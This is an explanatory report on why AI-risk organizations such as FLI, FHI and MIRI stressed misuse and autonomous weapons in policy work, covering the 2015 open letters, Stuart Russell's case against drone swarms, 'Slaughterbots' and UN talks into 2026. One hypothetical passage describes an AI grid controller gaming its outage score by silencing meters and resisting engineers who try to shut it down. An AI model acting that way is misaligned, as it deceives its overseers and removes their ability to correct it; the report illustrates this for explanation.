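# Why AI-Risk Organizations Focused on Misuse and Autonomous Weapons in Policy Work Before 2020

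## AI-risk organizations and the kinds of harm they worried about

AI-risk organizations are research institutes, companies and funders whose founders or backers feared that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a global catastrophe. Most of them worried chiefly about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its designers and users did not intend. They argued that if such a system were more capable than people, nobody might be able to correct it. Between 2015 and 2019 these groups began to address governments and the general public, who came to know them mainly for work on other dangers. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) campaigned against autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. In 2018 researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and elsewhere published a report on malicious uses of AI. In 2019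 the laboratory OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might use it to cause harm.

The mismatch shows in the achievements that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) highlights. FLI's *Our work* lists the first grant program for AI safety research, which ran from 2015 to 2017, near two short films about autonomous weapons. The films have drawn more than 75 million views, a larger audience than grant programs reach.

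### The organizations

The oldest of the groups is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, its first mission was to create a friendly, self-improving AI, and it turned to reducing the risk of an unfriendly one only later. The investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, were the field's main early funders.

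The philosopher Nick Bostrom started FHI in 2005 with a small part of the IT entrepreneur James Martin's gift of more than £70 million to Oxford. According to *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough 2025), the staff worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement until the early 2010s, when progress in machine learning drew them towards AI. FHI closed in April 2024. Tallinn, the astronomer Martin Rees and the philosopher Huw Price launched a counterpart at Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), in 2013.

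FLI followed in 2014, with Tallinn again among the founders and the physicist Max Tegmark as president. It was still a volunteer group in January 2015, when Elon Musk gave it $10 million for research. Galef (2015) announced the gift to its supporters in *January 2015 Newsletter*. OpenAI was founded at the end of 2015 with backing from Musk and Sam Altman.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, was the last of these organizations to take up AI risk and brought the most money to it. It made the subject a focus area in 2016 and the next year granted $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI. In 2019 it gave $55 million to a new Washington think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. By July 2022 it had given FHI over $20 million, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute* entry.

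These organizations shared funding and people. Musk's money reached FLI, FHI and OpenAI within about a year. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) reported that FHI's share was $1.5 million, for a unit that would work on policy. Daniel Dewey was an FHI researcher when he co-wrote FLI's research priorities, and he later assessed AI grants for Open Philanthropy. Because of these ties, if several of the groups had similar priorities in their policy work, they may not have reached them independently.

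### Misuse, accident, misalignment and structure

In a 2014 newspaper article, Stephen Hawking and three co-authors wrote that AI's short-term effects depend on who controls it, and its long-term effects on whether anyone can control it at all (reprinted in the University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015*, 2015). Much of the later debate followed this distinction. The fear that the wrong people will control AI is a fear of misuse, while the fear that nobody will is mostly a fear of misalignment.

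Policy analysts came to use a slightly different pair of terms, misuse and accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, described this division as a prevailing approach in the field and argued for adding a third category, structural risk. Both had ties to FHI, where Allan Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI.

To see how the terms differ, suppose a national grid company has an AI system decide which power stations run and where the electricity goes.

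Misuse is the simplest failure, in which the software does exactly what its user tells it to do, but the instructions are harmful. For example, a saboteur or a hostile government could take control of the software and order a blackout in a large city in midwinter.

Now suppose that an ice storm, rather than an attack, produces sensor readings unlike any in the system's training data. The system wrongly classifies them as a surge and disconnects several lines, and the blackout spreads. This is an accident in the everyday sense, because nobody intended the harm.

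Misalignment can occur even when the machine understands the situation correctly. Suppose the designers scored the system during training on how few outages the customers' meters reported. The score would rise if there were fewer outages, but also if meters stopped reporting, and a capable system may find the second route easier. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it dumps its container and cleans up the same dirt again. The paper also explains why the problem could grow with capability. For a system that selects whatever actions best complete its task, staying switched on is a natural subgoal, because it cannot complete the task once someone has shut it down. The system might therefore resist engineers who noticed the silent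 meters and tried to intervene.

To illustrate structural risk, suppose every grid company in the region runs such a system, and each finds it can cut prices by keeping fewer power stations in reserve. A cautious company loses customers, so reserves shrink everywhere until, one cold week, there isn't enough power to meet demand. Nobody has misused the systems, and none has malfunctioned. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give a real example, the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the emergency brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad compared with its competitors.

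The two-part scheme had no separate term for misalignment and put it under "accident", alongside car crashes and faulty sensors. An official who heard that a report covered accident risk could reasonably have thought only of crash testing and safety margins. People in the field later objected to the label too. One commenter on *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* read the post as a warning about catastrophes caused by negligence, which nobody intends but somebody is to blame for. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, disagreed that "accident" excuses anyone when a company has deployed a product, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them.

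Autonomous weapons don't fit neatly into any of these categories, which may be part of their appeal as a topic. *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, the Future of Life Institute's introduction for general readers, lists them first among the ways AI could be dangerous, ahead of misaligned goals. The institute's reasons span the categories. The wrong person could use such weapons for mass killing, and an arms race could lead to a war that nobody wanted. Designers would also make the weapons hard for an enemy to turn off, so their own side might lose control of them. Someone mainly worried about loss of control could therefore discuss weapons and still address part of that worry.

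### After "Superintelligence"

The public argument gained wide attention in 2014 with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argued that an AI able to improve itself might quickly far exceed human intelligence, which is called an intelligence explosion, and that humanity could cause its own extinction if it handled this badly. The book became a bestseller. Musk tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", Bill Gates recommended the book, and Hawking issued similar warnings.

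Khatchadourian found, however, that many prominent AI researchers thought Bostrom's views implausible, or a distraction from nearer problems, at a time when AI could barely guide a robot through a door. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called fear of AI a "Frankenstein complex". Jaron Lanier of Microsoft said the debate was really about religion.

Some AI and robotics researchers also felt insulted. Press stories about AI risk often carried *Terminator*-style pictures. In its introduction for general readers, the institute sympathizes with Rodney Brooks and other robotics pioneers who felt "unfairly demonized" by tabloids with their red-eyed metal monsters, and it points out that a misaligned superintelligence would need no robot body, only an internet connection. Etzioni complained to Inverse that Musk used "literally religious imagery to attack and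 impugn the field". Bostrom conceded to Inverse that too much negativity was bad for AI.

Bostrom had a practical reason to care how computer scientists heard him, since alignment work needed them and they were unlikely to volunteer if they heard an attack on their profession. Though he was the leading theorist of the subject, he plainly fitted his words to his listeners when he spoke to AI researchers at the Royal Society in 2015. He began by assuring them that he was no Luddite and that it would be tragic if machine intelligence never reached its full potential. Khatchadourian, who was in the hall, noticed that he avoided talk of existential risk, meaning threats of human extinction or permanent collapse, but still pressed the audience on the danger of building AI without thought for its ethical design.

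### The letter of January 2015

FLI had made the same kind of effort on a larger scale from January 2 to 5 of that year, when it gathered AI researchers, economists, lawyers and people from the AI-risk groups at a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Tallinn and CSER helped fund and organize the meeting. Tegmark told Khatchadourian that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the ground rules, which barred journalists and the sharing of anyone's talk without permission. The program opened with law and economics, and the session on an intelligence explosion came late on the second full day.

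A week later, the Future of Life Institute released an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The letter doesn't mention superintelligence, extinction or weapons. Its strongest warning is about "potential pitfalls", and the benefits it describes as possible include the end of disease and poverty. Its central demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." Researchers worried about self-driving cars could agree with that, as could Yudkowsky, and people from both camps signed. Bostrom and several MIRI staff were signatories, as were Etzioni and Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory. More than 8,000 people had signed by the time FLI published the list.

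The document that accompanied the letter, which Russell and colleagues later published in a journal, did discuss superintelligence. Its arrangement made the subject easier to accept. The short-term priorities come first, among them jobs, liability for driverless cars, privacy and autonomous weapons, on which the text poses questions (could anyone define autonomy precisely enough to enforce a ban?) and takes no side. Then come four technical problems:

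- verification: proving that a system meets its formal specification
- validity: making sure that a system which meets the specification does nothing unwanted
- security against manipulation by outsiders
- control: keeping people able to correct a system once it is running

The long-term half uses the same four headings for systems that might outperform people at most cognitive tasks. It presents misalignment as a harder case of an engineering problem the reader has already accepted.

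Russell and colleagues' argument did not depend on such systems being near. They argued that the probability of success only had to be "non-negligible", since people insure their homes without expecting a fire. They quoted an earlier panel of AI researchers that was skeptical of an intelligence explosion but still wanted more research. They also "vigorously" rejected the description of their agenda as anti-AI.

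Two people who worked on the project explained its purpose within days, in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to both texts, wanted to calm the hysteria and draw attention to near-term problems. He said superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, an FLI founder, wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people. These aims are different but compatible, and the wording allowed for both.

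The press ignored the open letter's careful wording. The headline of Statt's (2015) CNET report, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, was typical, and the report's first sentence featured a "sociopathic supercomputer". Krakovna was alarmed that reporters wrote almost exclusively about superintelligence. Then Musk announced his $10 million and warned that civilization might not recover from some outcomes, and *Popular Science* had to add a note admitting that it had underplayed FLI's interest in the subject.

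The letter is good evidence that FLI chose its words to win over skeptics, but poor evidence of concealment, because the long-term half was public and FLI was open about its purpose. Signing it changed few minds. In 2016 Etzioni again complained in print about Bostrom and the coverage of long-term risk, and Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

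### Two questions

By July 2015 FLI had published a second open letter, this one against autonomous weapons. This report uses the cases that follow, starting with that campaign, to answer two questions.

It is unclear whether the groups chose this focus on purpose. They may have thought misalignment the greater danger but talked about weapons and misuse because these were easier to explain. Musk came close to that reasoning in 2017. Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* quotes him telling American governors that people do not know how to react to AI until they "see robots going down the street killing people", because the danger seems "so ethereal". But plenty of people oppose killer robots in their own right, and some of those who worked on misuse may have done so because they thought it important. The groups may also have raised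 all of these risks, with governments taking up only the ones they recognized.

The focus on misuse and weapons may also have drawn attention away from longer-term risks. When Khatchadourian asked Bostrom in 2015 about researchers' growing interest in privacy, unemployment and weapons, Bostrom said he feared that it would "swallow up the concerns for the longer term", but allowed that it might be useful for building bridges to other communities. Which of these happened depends on whether officials who first met AI risk as a problem of weapons or misuse went on to take up misalignment, or assumed that weapons or misuse was the whole problem.

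## The campaign against autonomous weapons, from the 2015 open letter to the UN talks of 2026

AI-risk organizations joined the campaign against autonomous weapons several years after it began. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, and three colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, five years before FLI existed. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report urging governments to ban "killer robots". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations, started in April 2013. A year later governments began discussing the weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as landmines and blinding lasers.

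The campaigners drew most of their objections from the laws of war. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid harming civilians out of proportion to the military gain, and the campaigners doubted that software could make either judgment. They also feared an "accountability gap", in which nobody might have to answer for deaths because nobody knew in advance which targets a weapon would select. *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2015), an essay from the Campaign published in Scientific American a week after FLI's letter, puts these arguments first. By then the Campaign had 54 member organizations from 25 countries, and the CCW had held two expert meetings. FLI added the signatures of AI researchers and a different argument.

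### Stuart Russell in Geneva

The argument came from Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who helped write FLI's research priorities. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), Russell described how he became involved. In February 2013 he received an email from Human Rights Watch, to whose Northern California committee he belonged, asking him to support the new campaign. The email warned that robots might shoot children playing with toy guns and would lack the compassion that sometimes stops soldiers from killing civilians. Russell was confused at first, but then suggested starting with a professional code of conduct for computer scientists, with a rule such as "Do not design algorithms that can decide to kill humans."

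He already knew something about arms control from more than a decade of work on ways to verify the treaty banning nuclear tests. In April 2015 he addressed the CCW meeting in Geneva as an AI expert. The organizers wanted him to explain what autonomy meant, say whether autonomous weapons were feasible and assess the arguments for and against them.

He explained autonomy with the example of a chess program. Its programmers write the code and start it, but they don't choose the moves. The program soon reaches positions that nobody has seen before and works out which pieces to take. Similarly, the operator of an autonomous weapon launches it without knowing what its camera will detect. Neither machine needs to be conscious or malicious.

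Russell disagreed with other campaigners about how soon autonomous weapons could be built. Human Rights Watch and 20 winners of the Nobel Peace Prize were saying that someone could develop them within 20 to 30 years, while his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". Quadcopters could already fly in formation through narrow windows, and the software in self-driving cars could track people on video. A weapon would be easier to build than a self-driving car in one respect, because the car must not make mistakes, while an army may be satisfied with a weapon that works 80% of the time. The army can also send three of them at one target, and if they fail independently, at least one will succeed more than 99% of the time.

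Russell differed from the campaign mainly over what was wrong with the weapons. American and British delegates argued that machines would identify targets more accurately than people and so protect civilians, while the campaigners replied that machines would make terrible mistakes. Russell came to think that both sides were arguing about the wrong thing. The case for accuracy assumes that armies will use autonomous weapons much as they use piloted drones. If the weapons are cheap, more groups will have them and will use them more often, against other kinds of targets. Some of those groups will want to kill civilians, and accurate weapons will help them do it.

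Russell then argued that autonomous weapons would become cheap, selective and scalable weapons of mass destruction (WMDs). A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could carry three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range, and a standard shipping container could hold a million of these quadcopters. A million simultaneous attacks with piloted drones would require about a million pilots, but autonomous drones need no supervision, so whoever owns the container could launch them all at once. An attacker could program a swarm to kill, for example, every male in a city between the ages of 12 and 60 while leaving the buildings standing. The number of deaths could rise from ten to a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious threshold at which other countries would react.

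He doubted that morality or honor would sway governments that didn't trust each other to have either, so he appealed to "national self-interest". He was fitting his case against weapons to his audience, but nothing in his account suggests that he campaigned against weapons as a substitute for talking about misalignment. He had entered the weapons debate through a human rights group before FLI existed, and in 2015 he was also writing openly about misalignment.

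The speech did not win over the United States and Britain, the governments that mattered most. Russell was "extremely popular" with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but he suspected that the Americans and the British wanted to keep their military superiority. He could offer them the precedent of biological weapons. In 1966 American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson that these weapons, once perfected, would be cheap and widespread. Johnson's successor, Richard Nixon, became convinced that they would make the United States less secure and renounced them in 1969. Britain then helped start negotiations on the treaty that banned them.

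### The letter of July 2015

After Geneva, Russell and others in AI who wanted a treaty decided that slide presentations were not enough. On July 28, 2015, the Future of Life Institute (2015) released their open letter at the main international AI conference in Buenos Aires. Their definition of autonomous weapons includes an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet certain criteria, but excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones. The signatories thought such weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades".

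The letter's signatories argued that if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race would be virtually inevitable. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons require no costly or hard-to-obtain materials, so all significant military powers could mass-produce them, and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They would reach the black market and then terrorists, dictators and warlords, who could use them for assassinations or to kill the members of one ethnic group. The signatories accepted that replacing soldiers with machines would reduce the owner's casualties, but pointed out that it also makes going to war easier. They said AI could make battlefields safer without new tools for killing people. They therefore wanted a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

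The open letter also compared AI researchers to chemists and biologists, most of whom have no interest in building chemical or biological weapons and have supported the treaties against them. It said that most AI researchers likewise did not want to build AI weapons, and did not want others to "tarnish their field" by doing so and provoke a public backlash that would deprive society of the benefits of AI. Russell made the same point to NPR (2015). He described South Korean sentry robots that could track a person two miles away and could be switched to fire without human approval. He called the idea of robots hunting people "repulsive" and thought it could turn the public against AI research in general.

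The comparison with chemists shows that a ban can work even when a weapon is cheap and easy to make. It is a less convincing guide to what armies want, because Nixon gave up biological weapons after deciding that the United States was safer without them, whereas American delegates in Geneva were describing the advantages of autonomy. The signatories also asserted that one country's program would set off a race, but they did not explain what would persuade the leading country to stop.

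The letter does not mention civilians killed by mistake, the main worry of Human Rights Watch, or AI systems that pursue goals of their own, the main worry of FLI. A researcher who thought talk of superintelligence was nonsense could sign it without hesitation, and would have a professional reason to do so. The January letter had offered skeptics similar common ground, but it used general language about making AI systems do what people want, while this one called for a specific treaty.

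According to NPR, the letter was Russell's idea. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, wrote that Russell and the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh announced it in Buenos Aires and that FLI had "helped organize" it. A copy of the letter's web page in Ecohustler's *Slaughterbots* lists Walsh as the press contact and describes FLI's role as hosting, checking signatures and managing the list. FLI therefore did more than publish the letter, but the initiative came from Russell, who was already in the campaign.

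Published signature counts differ because people could keep signing for years. About 1,500 researchers had signed when the letter was released. A day later Tegmark reported over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people. Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015), which the campaign later updated, gives 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 others as of January 15, 2016. In 2022 Russell put the two totals at 4,667 and nearly 27,000. The early signatories included Hawking, Musk, Noam Chomsky, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, with 21 of his staff. Sauer (2016) noted in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* that autonomous weapons had drawn widespread media attention, particularly since the letter.

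Critics replied within days. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, pointed out that governments could not ban something they had not defined. CNAS (2015) reported that at the April meeting in Geneva, some participants thought existing systems already qualified as autonomous weapons, while Britain said such weapons "do not and may never" exist. Another critic argued that navies already used autonomous weapons, such as the Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships. One of the letter's organizers replied in The Conversation (*We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*) that the letter concerned only offensive weapons, and that antipersonnel mines had also existed before states banned them. The point about mines is sound, but the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons is harder to apply to a quadcopter than to a gun bolted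 to a ship.

Two shorter texts followed. In August 2017 Walsh organized a letter to the UN from the founders and heads of nearly 100 robotics and AI companies in 26 countries, including Musk, Hassabis and the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio. Conn (2017) presented it for FLI under the title *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban*, though in the letter's last sentence the signatories asked governments only to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". Formal talks were due to open in Geneva on the day the letter was released, but the UN had postponed them because a few states had not paid their fees.

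In July 2018 AI researchers and companies pledged not to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons, much as Russell had first proposed to Human Rights Watch. More than 160 organizations and 2,460 individuals from 90 countries signed, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Killer Robots Would Be 'Dangerously Destabilizing' Force in the World*. The founders of DeepMind signed this pledge too.

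### "Slaughterbots"

By 2017 Russell thought the campaigners were failing to explain the danger to the public or to officials. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he described meeting a very senior official at the US Defense Department. The official assured him "with a straight face" that the department's specialists saw no danger of such weapons seizing power like Skynet, the software that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Russell reasoned that if this official had no idea what the campaigners were talking about, probably nobody else did.

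Russell blamed the press in part, because articles about autonomous weapons usually carried pictures of Terminators. These led readers to think that the weapons were science fiction, or that the danger was a machine that became conscious and hated people. Russell wanted to replace those pictures with better ones, so he wrote a one-page outline for a short film. Little of the outline ended up in the film. The production company, Space Digital, came up with the central device, a sales pitch, and FLI paid for the production.

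"Slaughterbots" lasts just under eight minutes. At a product launch, the head of a fictional arms company shows off a drone that fits in his palm. It recognizes a face, dodges capture and fires a small charge into a mannequin's skull. He says a $25 million order will buy enough drones to kill half a city. News reports then show unknown attackers using the drones to murder members of Congress and student activists. At the end, Russell appears as himself and says the film shows the results of combining and miniaturizing technologies that already exist. The drones were all computer-generated, but many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the sales pitch was real.

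The campaigners showed the film at the CCW meeting in Geneva in November 2017. It had more than two million views by late December, and stills from it gradually replaced pictures of the Terminator in press articles about autonomous weapons. But the Russian ambassador angrily asked Russell why they were discussing science fiction, since such weapons could not exist "for another 25 or 30 years". Arms-control campaigners had been giving a similar estimate two years earlier. The states agreed to keep talking in 2018. Russell called this a small victory, because the talks required every state's consent and some people had worried that a few would block them. He thought a ban within ten years was less likely than not.

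The meeting with the official is relevant to whether weapons served as an introduction to misalignment. The official had heard "autonomous weapons" and thought of machines escaping human control, a less cinematic version of which was FLI's greatest worry. Russell treated this as a misunderstanding. In his view, a conscious, malicious Skynet had never been a real problem, and officials who had it in mind would dismiss the weapons too. To be taken seriously about weapons, he had to keep them separate from the idea of AI taking over. If anyone at FLI hoped the film would prepare viewers to worry about misalignment, it was poorly suited to that, since every drone in it does exactly what its user wants.

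### Scharre's objections and later drone warfare

The most detailed criticism of the film came from Paul Scharre of CNAS, who had led the Pentagon working group behind the US policy on autonomy in weapons. His article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), appeared that December. As propaganda, he wrote, the film "works great", but as an argument for a ban it "fails miserably". He accepted that engineers could build the drone. His quarrel was with four assumptions about how people would use it, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes in full:

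- governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction
- no effective defenses against them exist
- governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists
- terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks

Scharre thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". Russell answered in January 2018, again in IEEE Spectrum, with Tegmark, Ariel Conn and the physicist Anthony Aguirre, all three from FLI. They still considered it plausible that autonomous weapons could become scalable WMDs, and they called it wishful thinking to expect more security from an unregulated arms race. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 began a long test of several of these claims.

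Governments have produced small armed drones in quantity. The blog post *Drones* (2024) estimates that the war in Ukraine has made precision strikes 10 to 100 times cheaper but has not yet produced slaughterbots. Aguirre had estimated that AI could bring the cost of killing a person in war below $400. *What happens when war gets automated?*, a review by Founders Pledge, a charity that funds work on catastrophic risks, puts the cost of killing a Russian soldier with a Ukrainian drone at around $1,000. Russell and his co-authors were therefore close to right about the cost.

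They have been less right about autonomy. Founders Pledge mentions early reports of a Ukrainian drone that locks onto soldiers' faces and then fires, and it describes slaughterbots, using the word loosely, as a regular feature of the battlefield. In November 2026 activists against the weapons told the Associated Press that armies had in select instances used drones able to strike on their own but had not deployed them widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Russell had told Crowder that anyone who wanted to launch tens of thousands of drones would have to make them autonomous. Both armies in Ukraine have instead trained many pilots. This counts less against Russell than it seems to, because his warning concerned attacks launched all at once, and the need for pilots still limits those. But so far no government has used small drones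 as a weapon of mass destruction.

Scharre was too confident about defenses against small drones. He wrote that the US government was working on ways to "shoot down, jam, fry, hack, ensnare" them, and that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. Russell told Crowder that he knew of no effective countermeasure. A US Navy laser could shoot down one fairly large drone at a time, and a defending swarm would have to be waiting almost everywhere an attacker might strike.

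For a few years events favored Scharre. Many people had expected the Islamic State's improvised drones to become as serious a threat as its roadside bombs, but *How the Army Out-Innovated the Islamic State's Drones* (Brown, Askonas and Allen, 2020) described how the US Army had overcome them. The war in Ukraine then weakened his case. Nets and other physical barriers help, and *Moving Targets*, an article on what the war means for drone terrorism, lists them among the countermeasures along with jamming and interception, but none of these has been enough. Scharre's own think tank concluded in *Countering the Swarm* (2025) that there was "no silver bullet" and that every American unit would need to be able to defend itself against small drones. Choussat (2026) likewise argued that counter-drone technology had serious limits and that most of the technology for a slaughterbot already existed.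 If trained soldiers who expect an attack find these drones hard to stop, an unprepared crowd would probably do worse.

Scharre's predictions about terrorists have held up better. He accepted that they would have drones, writing that the technology for turning a hobby drone into a crude autonomous weapon was "already too ubiquitous to stop". In a final reply, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) pointed to an attack on a Russian air base in Syria with 13 homemade drones. He expected larger attacks with more autonomy, but thought it unlikely that such groups could ever attack on a scale that would count as mass destruction. None has so far. Nor had anyone carried out an autonomous assassination by January 2025, when the forecasting site Metaculus resolved a question on the subject as "no". But its forecasters give a 75% chance that slaughterbots will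 kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035.

The two sides also disagreed about what a treaty could do. Scharre argued that a ban would not stop terrorists from building crude weapons at home, and might not even cover the drones in the film, because they select their victims precisely. Russell thought the first objection missed the purpose of a ban. Anyone can find recipes for chemical weapons online, he told Crowder, but since the Chemical Weapons Convention nobody mass-produces them, partly because chemical companies must check who is placing large orders. A group with a few dozen drones might as well fly them by hand, so a treaty only has to prevent production by the tens of thousands. This is a good answer about terrorists, but it depends on the major military powers joining. Scharre's second objection applies to any ban based on the laws of war, which forbid indiscriminate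 weapons, but it has less force against a ban on all weapons that choose human targets.

Critics accused the film of exaggerating what drones could do, and its makers defended it on that point, so the exchange was only about weapons. Some of the makers also connected weapons to the larger problem of AI risk. Aguirre later argued, in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, that the issue deserved more attention from people worried about catastrophe, partly because a treaty could set a precedent for governing more advanced AI.

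### The treaty talks

The talks in Geneva have gone on since 2014 without producing binding rules. The CCW decides by consensus, which in practice gives each of its 128 member states a veto. In the early years the United States, Russia, Britain and Israel all opposed a treaty and considered existing law sufficient.

In late 2019 Tegmark invited a small group of supporters and opponents, including military and diplomatic experts, to his house in Boston to look for a compromise. One idea came from the St. Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams after a Russian engineer invented a musket ball that blew up inside the body. A modern version could set a minimum size and explosive payload for autonomous weapons, which would rule out swarms of tiny drones but let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines and fighter aircraft. Russell, who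 was there, thought it better than nothing, but worried that it would concede the principle that machines may decide whom to kill and that manufacturers would keep pressing for a lower limit.

The compromise fits Russell's argument about scale much better than it fits the campaign's moral case, under which a large autonomous tank is as objectionable as a small drone. Nothing came of the compromise, and the CCW's 2021 review conference ended without agreement on a treaty. The United States proposed a "non-binding code of conduct" instead. The Future of Life Institute had sent staff to the conference and released a second film to coincide with it.

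Russell predicted in 2022 that the diplomacy would move to the UN General Assembly, where no single country can block a decision. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution on the subject, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These resolutions aren't binding, but they show clearly what most governments want.

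Meanwhile, in 2023, the CCW's members gave their group of governmental experts a new mandate to formulate elements of an "instrument" by consensus, without deciding in advance whether it would be legally binding. The group was to report to the review conference of November 2026, and it finished in early September. Nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defined lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the text as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The definition partly met CNAS's objection of 2015. Later that month, FLI co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the Red Cross and others, at which ministers called for negotiations to begin in November.

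The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. In a video message to the conference, he asked for a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on binding rules.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal changed over the week. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and his account is partisan, but the Associated Press described the same outcome. On Monday, November 16, Russia blocked the agenda, though a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the main provisions were all in square brackets, which mark disputed text, with "consider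 and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were removed by half past three.

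The states decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could see the glass as half empty. Tegmark said that states had merely agreed to talk "for the 14th year, while these weapons enable atrocities". Russia and the United States can still veto any binding text in 2028, as they could in 2026.

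Løvold concluded that governments wanting a treaty will have to negotiate it elsewhere. In 2022, Russell had described two ways to do this. One is through the General Assembly, which adopted the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 after a consensus body had failed to agree on it. The other is outside the UN, where six non-governmental organizations started the movement that led to the ban on antipersonnel landmines. Although either method would get around the veto, Russia and the United States could still refuse to sign, and the arms race that the 2015 letter warned about depends mainly on countries like those.

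## The argument that a weapons treaty would prepare the way for governing advanced AI

FLI also hoped that agreeing on limits for autonomous weapons would give rival governments practice for a harder negotiation over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most or all of the intellectual tasks that people can do. The deadlock in Geneva has held up that practice. This argument for a treaty appears in neither the 2015 weapons letter nor "Slaughterbots".

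Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded FLI, explained this argument most fully in a November 2020 essay, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*. He posted it on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky started, and on the EA Forum, the online forum of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Many readers of both sites already believed that AGI could end in catastrophe, but Aguirre had the impression that some of them doubted whether autonomous weapons mattered much, and he wanted to change their minds.

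FLI usually had the opposite problem, with listeners who could imagine a dangerous drone but not a dangerous superintelligence. Aguirre had good reason to emphasize the connection between weapons and AGI to the essay's readers, so the essay may overstate how much that connection influenced FLI's earlier decisions.

### Weapons as a dry run

Aguirre called the governance of autonomous weapons a "dry-run, and precedent, for governance of AGI". His main parallel was the arms race. A company or country that thinks coming second would be disastrous will neglect safety to come first, whether it is building drones or AGI. Such races, he wrote, are "very easy to lose, but very difficult to win", because a country loses if it stays out or if the race leaves both sides in more danger than before. He gave the example of a nuclear power that destroys its enemy in a perfect first strike but still faces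 famine at home from the resulting nuclear winter.

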